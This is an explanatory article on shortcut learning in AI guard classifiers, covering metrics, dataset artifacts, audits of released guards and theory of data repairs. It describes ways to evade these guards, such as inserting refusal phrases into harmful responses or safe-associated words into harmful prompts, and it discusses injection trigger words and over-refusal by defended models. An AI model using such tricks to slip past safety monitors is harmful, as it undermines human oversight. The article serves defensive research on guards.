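# Removing dataset shortcuts from AI guard models: filtering, counterfactual data and debiased training

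## Guard models, their training data and the shortcuts they learn

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the AI system it protects, that labels prompts or responses as harmful or benign. Companies add guards to chatbots and AI agents because the main model's safety training does not stop every harmful exchange, and because they can update or recalibrate a guard without changing the main model. Guards learn from labelled examples. If those examples contain an accidental pattern, such as a word that occurs almost only in the harmful ones, a guard can reach a high test score by learning the pattern instead of how to identify harm. Researchers have tried to remove such patterns from the data or to train guards that ignore them, but it is not obvious that the resulting guards judge harm.

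### What a guard does

In prompt screening, the guard labels the user's message before the protected system answers, and the application then allows the message, blocks it, logs it or sends it to a person for review. In response screening, the guard labels the system's answer, with the prompt as context. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes both tasks as one function. A protected model F receives a prompt X and produces a response S = F(X), and the guard G returns three labels, G(X, S) = (prompt harmful or not, response harmful or not, refusal or compliance). The refusal label is included because harm labels alone cannot show that a system is over-cautious. In an example from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the response is harmless whether the system answers or refuses.

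Some guards look for prompt injection, which is text placed in an AI system's input to make it follow someone other than its user or operator. The text may come from the person typing, or from a web page or email that the system reads while doing a task. An injected instruction need not mention anything dangerous, so a detector has to recognise an attempt to take control rather than a harmful topic. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes these detectors as small models that need little compute and run before the protected system, without needing its response.

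A guard model usually outputs a verdict, with a score for it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard that Meta built from a 7-billion-parameter language model. It takes in a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the AI agent. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. The probability of the first word serves as the score. Many later guards follow this design, and some add to it, such as the GuardReasoner models, which also write out their reasoning. Guard models are small compared with the systems they protect. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guards at 1 to 9 billion parameters, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt guard with 0.8 billion.

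### Thresholds and metrics

The operator picks a threshold t, and the guard flags every input that scores t or higher. Lowering t catches more harmful inputs but also flags more benign ones. The best setting depends on the application, because a guard's errors have different consequences in a consumer chatbot than in a security research tool. The same trade-off appears between two versions of Nvidia's Aegis guard, Permissive and Defensive, which *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) tested on six benchmarks at a threshold of 0.5. The Defensive version caught 90.1% of harmful prompts on average, against 79.8% for the Permissive one, but only 61.3% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, against 70.7%.

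Most metrics are calculated from the counts in a confusion table. The table below is for a prompt-injection detector that Akhi (2026) trained in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*. Akhi tested the detector on 1,229 prompts, and most of the attacks among them were of types absent from the training data. The counts are rounded averages over three training runs.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it |
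|---|---|---|
| Attack (811) | 533 true positives | 278 false negatives |
| Benign (418) | 24 false positives | 394 true negatives |

Recall is the share of attacks that the guard flags, 533/811 or 65.7%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, 533/557 or 95.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), here 77.9%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags, 24/418 or 5.7%. False positives on benign inputs that share words or form with attacks are called over-defense.

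These numbers can be misleading. A rule that flags everything has 100% recall and 66.0% precision on this test, because two thirds of the prompts are attacks. Its F1 is 79.5%, higher than the trained detector's, although its false positive rate is 100%. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only one prompt in a hundred were an attack, the trained detector's recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 10%. This is a reason to compare recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that does this, setting one threshold at a low false positive rate and checking whether it still holds on datasets left out of training.

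AUROC summarizes a guard's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold t varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A guard with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold its operator has set.

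### How the training data come about

A dataset artifact is a pattern that correlates with a label because of how people collected or generated the data, rather than because of what the label means. The idea predates guard models. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examined a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and they often added "not" to make a contradiction. A classifier could do well without seeing the first sentence. Artifacts have more ways to enter guard data, because these datasets usually combine several sources and involve at least one language model.

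Developers start with harmful prompts. Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations in the AI company Anthropic's harmlessness data. Rao and colleagues generated most of theirs with language models, covering 13 kinds of harm, and rewrote some as jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) by combining two to seven tactics drawn from real chats. Generated prompts tend to follow a few patterns. Tasawong and colleagues point out that in WildGuard's training set the harmful prompts are typically commands ("Write a blog post...") and the safe ones questions, so sentence form and opening words correlate with the label. Synthetic prompts also tend to be cleaner and more explicit than what people type, and *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its generator drifted towards longer prompts than requested. If only one class is generated, or the two classes come from different generators,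 style and length also become artifacts.

The benign prompts often come from other sources, such as ordinary chat logs or collections of instructions for training assistants. Li and Liu assembled 61,089 benign examples and 15,666 injections, mainly from 20 public datasets. The source can then reveal the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on a benchmark of 17 datasets, six with only malicious prompts and five with only benign ones. Any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also identifies the label. Email formatting, for example, points to a corpus of harmless company mail. Vocabulary is a particular problem in injection data, since "ignore" is common in attacks and much rarer in everyday requests. Position is also a problem when the injected instruction always appears at the same place in a document. Developers know about some of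 these problems, and Rao and colleagues included benign prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones.

Guard models that screen responses also need training data with answers to the prompts. Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to a set of language models with an instruction to comply or refuse. More generally, according to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), developers get unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without such training. Refusal wording then becomes correlated with the label "unharmful", even though a response can open with an apology and still give the dangerous instructions. Any other difference in style between the two groups of models would also be correlated with the label.

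In the last step, people or another model label the data. Inan and colleagues had their in-house red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) label 13,997 prompts and responses. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the responses they had generated, then compared its labels on a sample of 500 items with human votes. Agreement was 92% for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm. If a labelling model repeatedly mislabels the same kind of text, the guard can learn that error as a rule, whereas random mistakes would only add noise.

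Developers may add more variety at the end of dataset construction, which can introduce new artifacts. The HaloGuard developers at first translated only their harmful prompts into other languages, and the resulting guard classified a Chinese sentence about nice weather as unsafe with near certainty. Artifacts can also carry over when developers combine datasets. The corpus used to train GuardReasoner pools four earlier ones, including WildGuard's, so it may include their artifacts.

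### Why a held-out split does not reveal a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artifact and fails where the artifact no longer goes with the label. The cue is the observable feature the rule uses, such as a word, a sentence form or a length. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

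Developers usually test a classifier by splitting the data at random, training on one part and scoring the classifier on the other. Both parts then contain the same artifacts. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in all but a fraction ε of the examples. A guard that uses only the cue will have an expected accuracy of 1 − ε on the held-out part, while a guard that judges content perfectly will have an accuracy of 1. If ε is 0.01, the first guard scores 99%, which would worry few developers. More data of the same kind does not help, because ε stays the same.

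A random split can hide a detector's weaknesses. Akhi's detector scored 100% on a random split of data built from shared templates, where 70.1% of the held-out prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Part of that drop comes from unfamiliarity with encoded or divided text, so shortcuts don't explain all of it. Fomin also reports a drop, from an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out examples from familiar datasets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. One improvement is to split by concept. The HaloGuard developers kept each prompt on the same side of the split as its variants, translations and benign counterpart, so that no near-copy of a training prompt could appear in the test set. This prevents leakage of individual prompts, but the training and test prompts still come from the same generator and share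 its style.

A guard model's score on a dataset it wasn't trained on is hard to interpret. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports on one guard design trained separately on three datasets. Each version did best on the test set from its own dataset. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, the version trained there had an F1 of 83.7 and the other two had about 70. Shortcuts could produce this pattern, but so could disagreement over labels, because the makers of these datasets do not all draw the line between harmful and benign in the same place.

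### Four remedies and one question

Adversarial filtering removes training examples that simple classifiers label correctly. A classifier too simple to capture a text's meaning probably relied on a shortcut to label it, so a guard model trained on the remaining examples should rely more on content.

A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ in what decides the label and as little as possible otherwise, such as a request for help with arson and a fire investigator's question that uses much the same words. A guard model cannot use a cue that both examples share to tell them apart.

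Benign contrast prompts are harmless prompts written with the words or form typical of harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. They don't have to be paired with a harmful version, and they mostly target over-defense.

A debiased objective keeps the same training examples but changes the loss to discourage the model from relying on a known or suspected cue. For example, it may give less weight to examples that a classifier using only that cue gets right.

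Each of these can improve a guard's score on the problem it was designed for, but the repaired guard may have found another cue instead of learning to judge content. This happened when Akhi tried to widen the detector's coverage. Adding 24 attacks in encoded or divided form to the training data raised detection of malicious prompts in unfamiliar encodings from 23.3% to 96.0%, but correct verdicts on harmless prompts in those same encodings fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data contained no benign prompts of that form, and the detector had learned to treat encoded text as an attack. Testing only on attacks would have made the change look like a success. Fewer false positives would not be enough to show that a guard judges content either, because a guard that flags less of everything also has fewer of them.

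To separate the two explanations, a tester has to change the cue and the content independently. A guard that judges content should keep its verdict when only the cue changes, and should change its verdict when harmful content is made harmless but the cue stays. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, formalise the first test as a flip rate, the share of inputs x for which g(x) ≠ g(T(x)), where g is the guard's decision and T edits only the cue. For guards whose verdicts vary on identical input, they repeat each call, compare the probability of blocking before and after the edit, and include a placebo edit that changes only the formatting.

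They insist on the edit because weaker evidence can mislead. A cue may predict the labels in a dataset without the guard using it, and even a correlation between the cue and the guard's verdicts may come from other things that accompany the cue. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that they set up as a guard, blocked safe actions about 10 percentage points more often when the record contained a certain marker, but rewriting the marker changed its blocking rate by 0.00 points.

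Tests of a repaired guard have to include cues that the repair did not target, or they will miss any substitute cue the guard has come to rely on. Such tests are hard to write. Editing a cue can slightly change the meaning of the text, so a changed verdict may be justified, and nobody can write edits for a cue they have not thought of. Testing on whole datasets from unfamiliar sources covers some of the unknown cues because many features change at once, but a drop in the score does not show which of those features the guard was using.

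## What audits of datasets and released guards found

Several research groups have searched guard training sets for shortcut cues and then tested, without retraining, whether released guards respond to them. Their audits cover words in prompts, refusals in responses, and the position and vocabulary of text that injection defences judge.

### Question words in WildGuard's training data

Tasawong and colleagues ranked the words in WildGuard's training prompts by local mutual information (LMI), a measure of how strongly a word w goes with a label y:

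LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The logarithm is positive when the label is more common among occurrences of the word than in the whole dataset. The factor p(w, y), the probability that the word and label occur together, keeps rare words from ranking highest. Suppose half the data is harmful. A word with p(w, harmful) = 0.08 that occurs in harmful prompts 80% of the time scores 0.08 × ln 1.6, or about 0.038. A word that occurs only in harmful prompts, but with p(w, harmful) = 0.001, scores 0.001 × ln 2, or about 0.0007. The ranking therefore favours common but imperfect cues, since such a cue can help a classifier on many more training examples than a rare, perfect one.

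Words and punctuation that have little to do with harm were tied to both the "safe" and "harmful" labels. The five entries most strongly tied to "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The words tied to "harmful" included "Write", "Create", "Generate", "for", "of" and "the".

To test whether guards use such words, Tasawong and colleagues drew between 1 and 100 harmful-associated words at random and gave them to a guard as a prompt, with no sentence structure. They tested WildGuard and NemoGuard, an Nvidia guard trained on a different dataset, using words from each guard's own training data. Both guards generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with random vocabulary. The researchers also added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then missed up to 20 of them and NemoGuard up to 135. Without the added words,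 they missed about 5 and 40, judging by their recall on the same prompts.

These tests are somewhat artificial. A string of disconnected words has no correct label, and Feng and colleagues object that adding many words tied to one class may change a prompt's meaning or provide real evidence about its label.

### WildGuard on XSTest and OR-Bench

Tasawong and colleagues also ran six guards on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks are contrast sets, which include safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 450 prompts, including safe ones such as a question about how not to "bomb" a test at school. The researchers used the 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a much larger set, and only the hard subset of its safe prompts. The table gives recall and precision in percent, at a threshold of 0.5.

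| Guard | XSTest recall | XSTest precision | OR-Bench recall | OR-Bench precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.5 | 77.9 | 59.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.0 | 95.7 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| Aegis Permissive 7B | 80.7 | 76.3 | 89.9 | 43.6 |
| Aegis Defensive 7B | 89.0 | 70.1 | 98.0 | 38.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 91.5 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 39.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 92.5 | 83.0 | 94.2 | 46.1 |

WildGuard has the best precision of the six guards on XSTest and the second worst on OR-Bench. Its scores imply fewer than seven false positives on XSTest and about 1,020 on OR-Bench. Llama Guard 3 flagged only about 210 of the same safe OR-Bench prompts, but it missed many more of the harmful ones. Changing WildGuard's threshold would probably not fix this problem, because it is extremely confident in both its right and wrong verdicts.

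Tasawong and colleagues attribute the gap to keywords. In WildGuard's training data, safe-associated keywords make up 33.0% of the average safe prompt and harmful-associated ones 16.5%. The safe prompts in XSTest have a similar mix, 29.4% and 13.2%. The safe prompts in OR-Bench reverse the proportions, at 14.6% and 29.8%, so they look more like the harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data.

This can only be part of the explanation. The harmful prompts in XSTest contain even more safe-associated keywords than the safe ones do (36.2%), and WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them. A guard that mostly counted keywords would have missed them. NemoGuard is also a counterexample. Judged by the keywords in its own training data, OR-Bench's safe prompts look safe and XSTest's look harmful, yet its precision was 83.0% on XSTest and 46.1% on OR-Bench. All six guards had lower precision on OR-Bench,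 which suggests that its safe prompts are harder for every guard, or that harmful prompts make up less of the test, which lowers precision. But WildGuard's precision dropped by 58.5 points, compared with 23 to 37 points for the other five.

WildGuard's training set may also explain the extra drop. Rao and colleagues generated some of their benign prompts to match the ten categories of XSTest, such as homonyms, figurative language and historical events. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists XSTest as in-domain for WildGuard. WildGuard's 98.4% precision on XSTest may therefore reflect how well it learned one family of harmless prompts, while OR-Bench contains others. The benchmark scores cannot distinguish this explanation from the keyword one, and both may be true.

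One contrast set is a poor basis for judging a repair, especially if the developers modelled the repair on it, but the practice continues. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports a false positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest for a guard trained on WildGuard's data, and concludes that the guard is robust against over-refusal. Its comparison includes ARBITER, a guard from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), which was trained in three versions, one of them on the same data. A different contrast set would not necessarily have exposed WildGuard's problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on NotInject, a set of benign prompts containing words typical of injection attacks, in which WildGuard flagged only 2.65% of prompts even when each contained three such words.

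Benchmark labels are also open to doubt. *GLiGuard* (2026) analyzes the false positives of another guard. Some came from harmless or figurative uses of words such as "charge" and "punish", which is what a keyword shortcut would produce. In a notable portion of cases, though, the "safe" label was itself debatable, as with questions about lethal methods or covert poisoning. The developers conclude that their guard's actual false positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the same doubt applies to any audit that assumes benchmark labels are correct.

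### Refusals and the label "unharmful"

Feng and colleagues audited two response-screening datasets that label each response for refusal and harm. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful", while 78% of the other responses are labeled "harmful". In GR-Train, the corpus for the GuardReasoner models, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are harmful. A guard can therefore learn to treat any sign of refusal as proof that a response is harmless and make almost no errors on refusals in training.

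Some of this imbalance comes from how the labels are defined. Rao and colleagues count a response that first refuses and then complies as compliance, so it cannot be counted as a harmful refusal. Some harmful responses in WildGuardMix may contain refusal language that the label count misses.

Feng and colleagues tested whether guards use the cue by inserting a short refusal expression into responses labeled harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. Their failure rate is the share of all harmful responses that the guard flagged before the edit but passed after at least one of three such insertions. As a control, they inserted three sentences that express no refusal. The table gives both rates in percent, for insertions at the start of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set.

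| Guard | Training data | Refusal inserted | Control inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
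| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Refusal language can cause some guards to miss harmful content. WildGuard caught 67.4% of the harmful responses before refusal language was inserted, but missed more than half of those afterwards. Inserting control sentences had almost no effect, which rules out the explanation that any inserted text confuses the guard. The weakness also appeared when the refusal language was placed elsewhere in the response, and on a second test set, where WildGuard's failure rate reached 59.4%.

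Mistaking the edited response for a real refusal explains some of the failures, but many happened without it. Feng and colleagues checked this with the five guards that also output a refusal label. When an insertion changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal label from compliance to refusal in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was 19%.

### The Aegis 2.0 comparison

The two guards at the bottom of the table failed only slightly more often with a refusal than with a control sentence. Their training data come from Aegis 2.0, a dataset of 34,248 samples that Ghosh and colleagues built at Nvidia. Most of its responses came from an early model that complied with many harmful requests, so refusals were scarce. To correct this, they had a second model write 5,200 safe responses to harmful prompts. They asked for a mix of outright refusals and responses that offer a different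 kind of help, explain the consequences or change to a safer topic. Feng and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why the guards are less sensitive to refusal language.

The comparison is observational, because Feng and colleagues tested finished guards that differ in much more than the 5,200 responses. WildGuard started from Mistral 7B, whereas Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard from Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted only a small part of its parameters. Most of WildGuard's prompts are synthetic, while those in Aegis 2.0 come largely from existing collections. The labels also come from different procedures. Any of these differences could affect how a guard reacts to a refusal. Model size also seems to matter, since in the three families with two sizes the smaller guard's failure rate was 6 to 7 points higher on average. Qwen3Guard 8B's failure rate stayed between 2% and 6% in all six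 combinations of test set and position, but its developers have not disclosed its training data, so it is unclear whether similar examples explain the result.

It is also unclear why the added responses should help. All of them are safe and some are plain refusals, so in Aegis 2.0 too a refusal is good evidence for the label "unharmful". Contradicting the shortcut would take harmful responses that contain refusal language, which Ghosh and colleagues did not set out to add. The varied safe responses may make a guard learn features of safe answers other than refusal wording, but this is a guess.

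Training on Aegis 2.0 did not protect against other cues either. NemoGuard, which was trained on it, missed up to 135 harmful prompts after Tasawong and colleagues added safe-associated words. WildGuard was more robust in that test.

### Position, trigger words and topic in injection defences

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, audited defences by changing one feature of a benign prompt at a time: moving a task to a later position, including a trigger word (one common in attacks), or using a topic absent from the defence's training data. They studied external prompt guards and chat models fine-tuned to resist injection with the StruQ and SecAlign methods. They tested the external guards only on trigger words, so the position and topic results do not apply to those guards.

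Li and colleagues measured what percentage of ordinary benign prompts each external guard flagged. They did the same for 113 benign prompts from NotInject that each contain three trigger words, then removed those words and ran the guards again.

| External guard | Ordinary benign prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
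| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Removing the trigger words from a set of prompts lowered ProtectAI's rate by 30 points, the rates of Lakera Guard, Prompt Guard 2 and FMOPS by 8 to 11, and Deepset's by 1. Most of these effects are much smaller than the differences between the first two columns, which Li and colleagues emphasise and which reach 49 points for Lakera Guard. Removing the words is the cleaner test, because the first two columns come from different sets of prompts that differ in more than their trigger words.

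Lakera Guard still flagged almost half the prompts after their trigger words were removed, so something else about these prompts must cause most of its false positives. Prompt Guard 2 had few false positives, but nearly all of them depended on the trigger words. Deepset and FMOPS flag about two thirds of ordinary prompts, so it is hard to learn anything from them about specific cues.

The fine-tuned chat models reacted less to trigger words, and less consistently. Li and colleagues had them classify prompts as injections or not. Llama 3 with SecAlign wrongly flagged 0% of ordinary benign prompts and 15.9% of benign prompts with trigger words. For Mistral with SecAlign, the rates were 0.1% and 0%. Each model's two rates again come from different sets of prompts.

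Position had a far larger effect on the chat models. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second.

Some of this effect may be the defence working as intended. StruQ trains a model to obey one field of the prompt and treat another as data, and the Llama template put the second question in a separate input field. The Mistral template put both questions in the same instruction block, yet refusals still rose from 2.4% to 62.2% with StruQ and from 1.1% to 89.6% with SecAlign. The Mistral results are therefore better evidence of a position shortcut than the Llama results.

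The topic test is the weakest of the three. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell after fine-tuning, for instance from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar topics, but they did not compare the results with accuracy on familiar topics. Three of the four averages for the fine-tuned models also match those from the two-question test, so the position effect may explain the drop.

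### UNMASK and automatic search for cues

All of these audits began with a suspicion about a particular kind of cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a four-step method that generates such suspicions automatically and then tests them.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for negation words.
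2. The method runs this code on labelled examples and keeps the patterns that go with a label more often than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of patterns. The association has to hold up on a separate part of the data.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the usual one. If the trained classifier predicts the usual label there more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern stays in.
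4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.

The final measure is the average of p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text), where y is the label that goes with the pattern. If the average is clearly negative, the classifier was using the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava first tried this with two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The search produced ten patterns, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model used the pattern with the strongest association in the data (an odds ratio of 10), which an audit based only on counts would have ranked as the most serious problem.

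They also tried the method on CivilComments-WILDS, a large toxicity dataset of online comments. Six of the ten patterns it found contained names of religious, racial or other identity groups, and both models relied on all ten. Removing a pattern lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points. These figures are upper bounds on each pattern's effect, because the edits often removed several patterns at once.

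Derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, but whether they are a shortcut is debatable, since insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about sentiment classification, where positive and negative words correlate with the label because they express it. The method can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

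On actual safety data, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search and did not test a classifier. In the safety part of RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between answers, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, which resembles the imbalance in WildGuardMix. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a guard built on a large language model, although nothing in the method seems to prevent it. The search would still miss some shortcuts, because a line of code cannot capture topic, style and other patterns of meaning.

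Retraining the last layer of a BERT toxicity classifier on data balanced for the patterns raised accuracy in the worst-performing combination of identity group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Another repair trained BERT alongside a shallow model that saw only the patterns. Compared with the same repair based on a simple word list, it made fewer errors on harmless comments but more errors on toxic ones for each of the eight identity groups.

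### From an audit to a repair

The editing tests show that some released guards depend on certain cues. They don't show where the dependence came from, so correcting the dataset may not remove it. A guard might have learned to associate refusals with harmlessness from its base model, which often has its own safety training.

Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard with and without the 5,200 added responses and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. With the added responses, F1 for response harm rose from 0.847 to 0.883 on XSTest prompts, but it fell from 0.771 to 0.757 on WildGuard's test set and from 0.876 to 0.866 on their own test set. These scores do not show whether the added responses changed how much refusal language misleads the guard. Running Feng and colleagues' insertion test on both versions would show this.

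## What theory predicts when one shortcut is removed

A repair that changes the training data to remove one shortcut also changes how well every other cue predicts the label. A small invented dataset shows how this can make a second shortcut more accurate. Several papers use simple models or controlled experiments to work out how different repairs affect a classifier.

### Two cues in one dataset

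Suppose a developer has 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. Cue A is a trigger word, cue B is the imperative form, and prompts without B are questions. Each cue occurs in 450 of the harmful prompts and 50 of the benign ones. A guard that flags every prompt with A classifies 90% of the prompts correctly, and so does one that flags every prompt with B.

The developer notices false positives on the trigger word and adds 400 benign contrast prompts, all questions that contain A. The table gives the number of prompts with each combination of cues, assuming the two cues are independent within each class of the original data. The last two columns show what the developer would still have to add to balance both cues.

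| Cues in the prompt | Harmful | Benign, original | Benign, after the repair | Harmful still to add | Benign still to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 405 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 400 |
| A only | 45 | 45 | 445 | 400 | 0 |
| B only | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 405 | 405 | 400 | 0 |

After the repair, flagging by A is right for 450 harmful and 450 benign prompts out of 1,400, or 64.3%, the same accuracy as calling every prompt benign. Flagging by B is right for 450 harmful and 850 benign prompts, or 92.9%, so it is more accurate than it was before the repair.

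The trigger word (A) also still helps predict the label. Of the 500 prompts without it, 450 are benign, so its absence makes a benign label more likely. The developer added only questions, so the commands are unchanged. Of the 410 commands with the trigger word, 405 are harmful, compared with 45 of the 90 without it. A guard that combines the two cues could still flag "Ignore the typo in line 3 and translate the rest".

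To balance the data, the developer needs to add 400 benign commands with the trigger word, 400 harmful questions with it and 400 harmful questions without it. Each combination of prompt form (command or question) and trigger word (present or absent) then occurs equally often among the 1,300 harmful and 1,300 benign prompts, so no rule based only on these two features, A and B, does better than guessing.

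Balancing each cue separately would not be enough. If the developer instead added 400 benign commands without the trigger word and 800 harmful questions without it, each cue would occur in 450 of the 1,300 prompts in each class. A guard that flagged prompts with both cues or neither would still be right 80.8% of the time. With 20 such cues there are over a million combinations, so nobody can balance them all in a real dataset.

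### Why edits teach only about the features they change

Counterfactual pairs seem to avoid this problem, because both members of a pair share every cue that the edit leaves unchanged. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed such pairs using a linear model fitted by least squares to unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features x_r, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features x_s, whose relation to the label may change after training. Given the label, x_r and x_s are normally distributed with means yμ_r and yμ_s respectively. A model trained on these data uses both sets of features, since nothing in the data distinguishes the robust ones from the spurious ones.

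An edit flips the label and shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, which moves their mean to that of the other class. The spurious features x_s stay the same, so each value of x_s now appears once with each label. As a result, x_s has zero covariance with the label, and least squares gives it no weight. The editor does not need to know what the spurious features are.

The same step produces a limitation when the editor changes only some of the robust features, x_r1, and leaves the others, x_r2, as they were. Then x_r2 also appears once with each label and gets no weight, just like a shortcut. For example, if every pair makes a harmful prompt benign by changing its stated purpose, a guard could learn to consider the purpose but ignore whether the prompt asks for working instructions.

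Joshi and He also show that incomplete edits can be worse than none. They measure error as the mean squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses only robust features, on test data where x_s is unrelated to the label. All variances and the lengths of μ_r and μ_s are 1. Let m be the squared length of μ_r1, which is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. Without any edits, the error is 1/6. Joshi and He state that incomplete edits do worse than this if m < 0.767, but their proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features. Including it gives an error of (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) and lowers the threshold to 1/2, so their conclusion still holds in this model, but only for edits that cover less than half of the robust signal.

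One test of this idea used the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 1,400 training examples and one type of edit at a time. A model trained on pairs that differed by inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that type, while a model trained on ordinary data scored 74.9%. On pairs that differed in negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. Training on broader types of edit generalized better to other types. The disadvantage of training on edited pairs also mostly disappeared when they made up 10% of a training set of 7,000. Ordinary examples help the model keep some weight on robust features that the edits don't change, but by the same logic they also preserve some weight on the shortcuts.

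Edits can also add artifacts. In the edited data, negation words appeared with the contradiction label even more often than in the original. Accuracy on a test with misleading negation was 49.6% after training on the edited pairs and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

### How removing a useless feature can lower accuracy

A developer could instead delete the cue from the input, for example by masking the trigger word. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can raise the error even when the data contain no noise and the content already determines the label, so the cue adds no information.

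In Khani and Liang's linear model, core features z determine both the target y and the spurious feature s. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in some models of this kind.

The paper's simplest case has two core features, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example is z = (1, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2.

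- Without s, the model learns the prediction 2z₁. It gives z₂ no weight because z₂ was zero in training.
- With s, the model learns z₁ + s, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². Substituting for s turns this into 2z₁ + αz₂.

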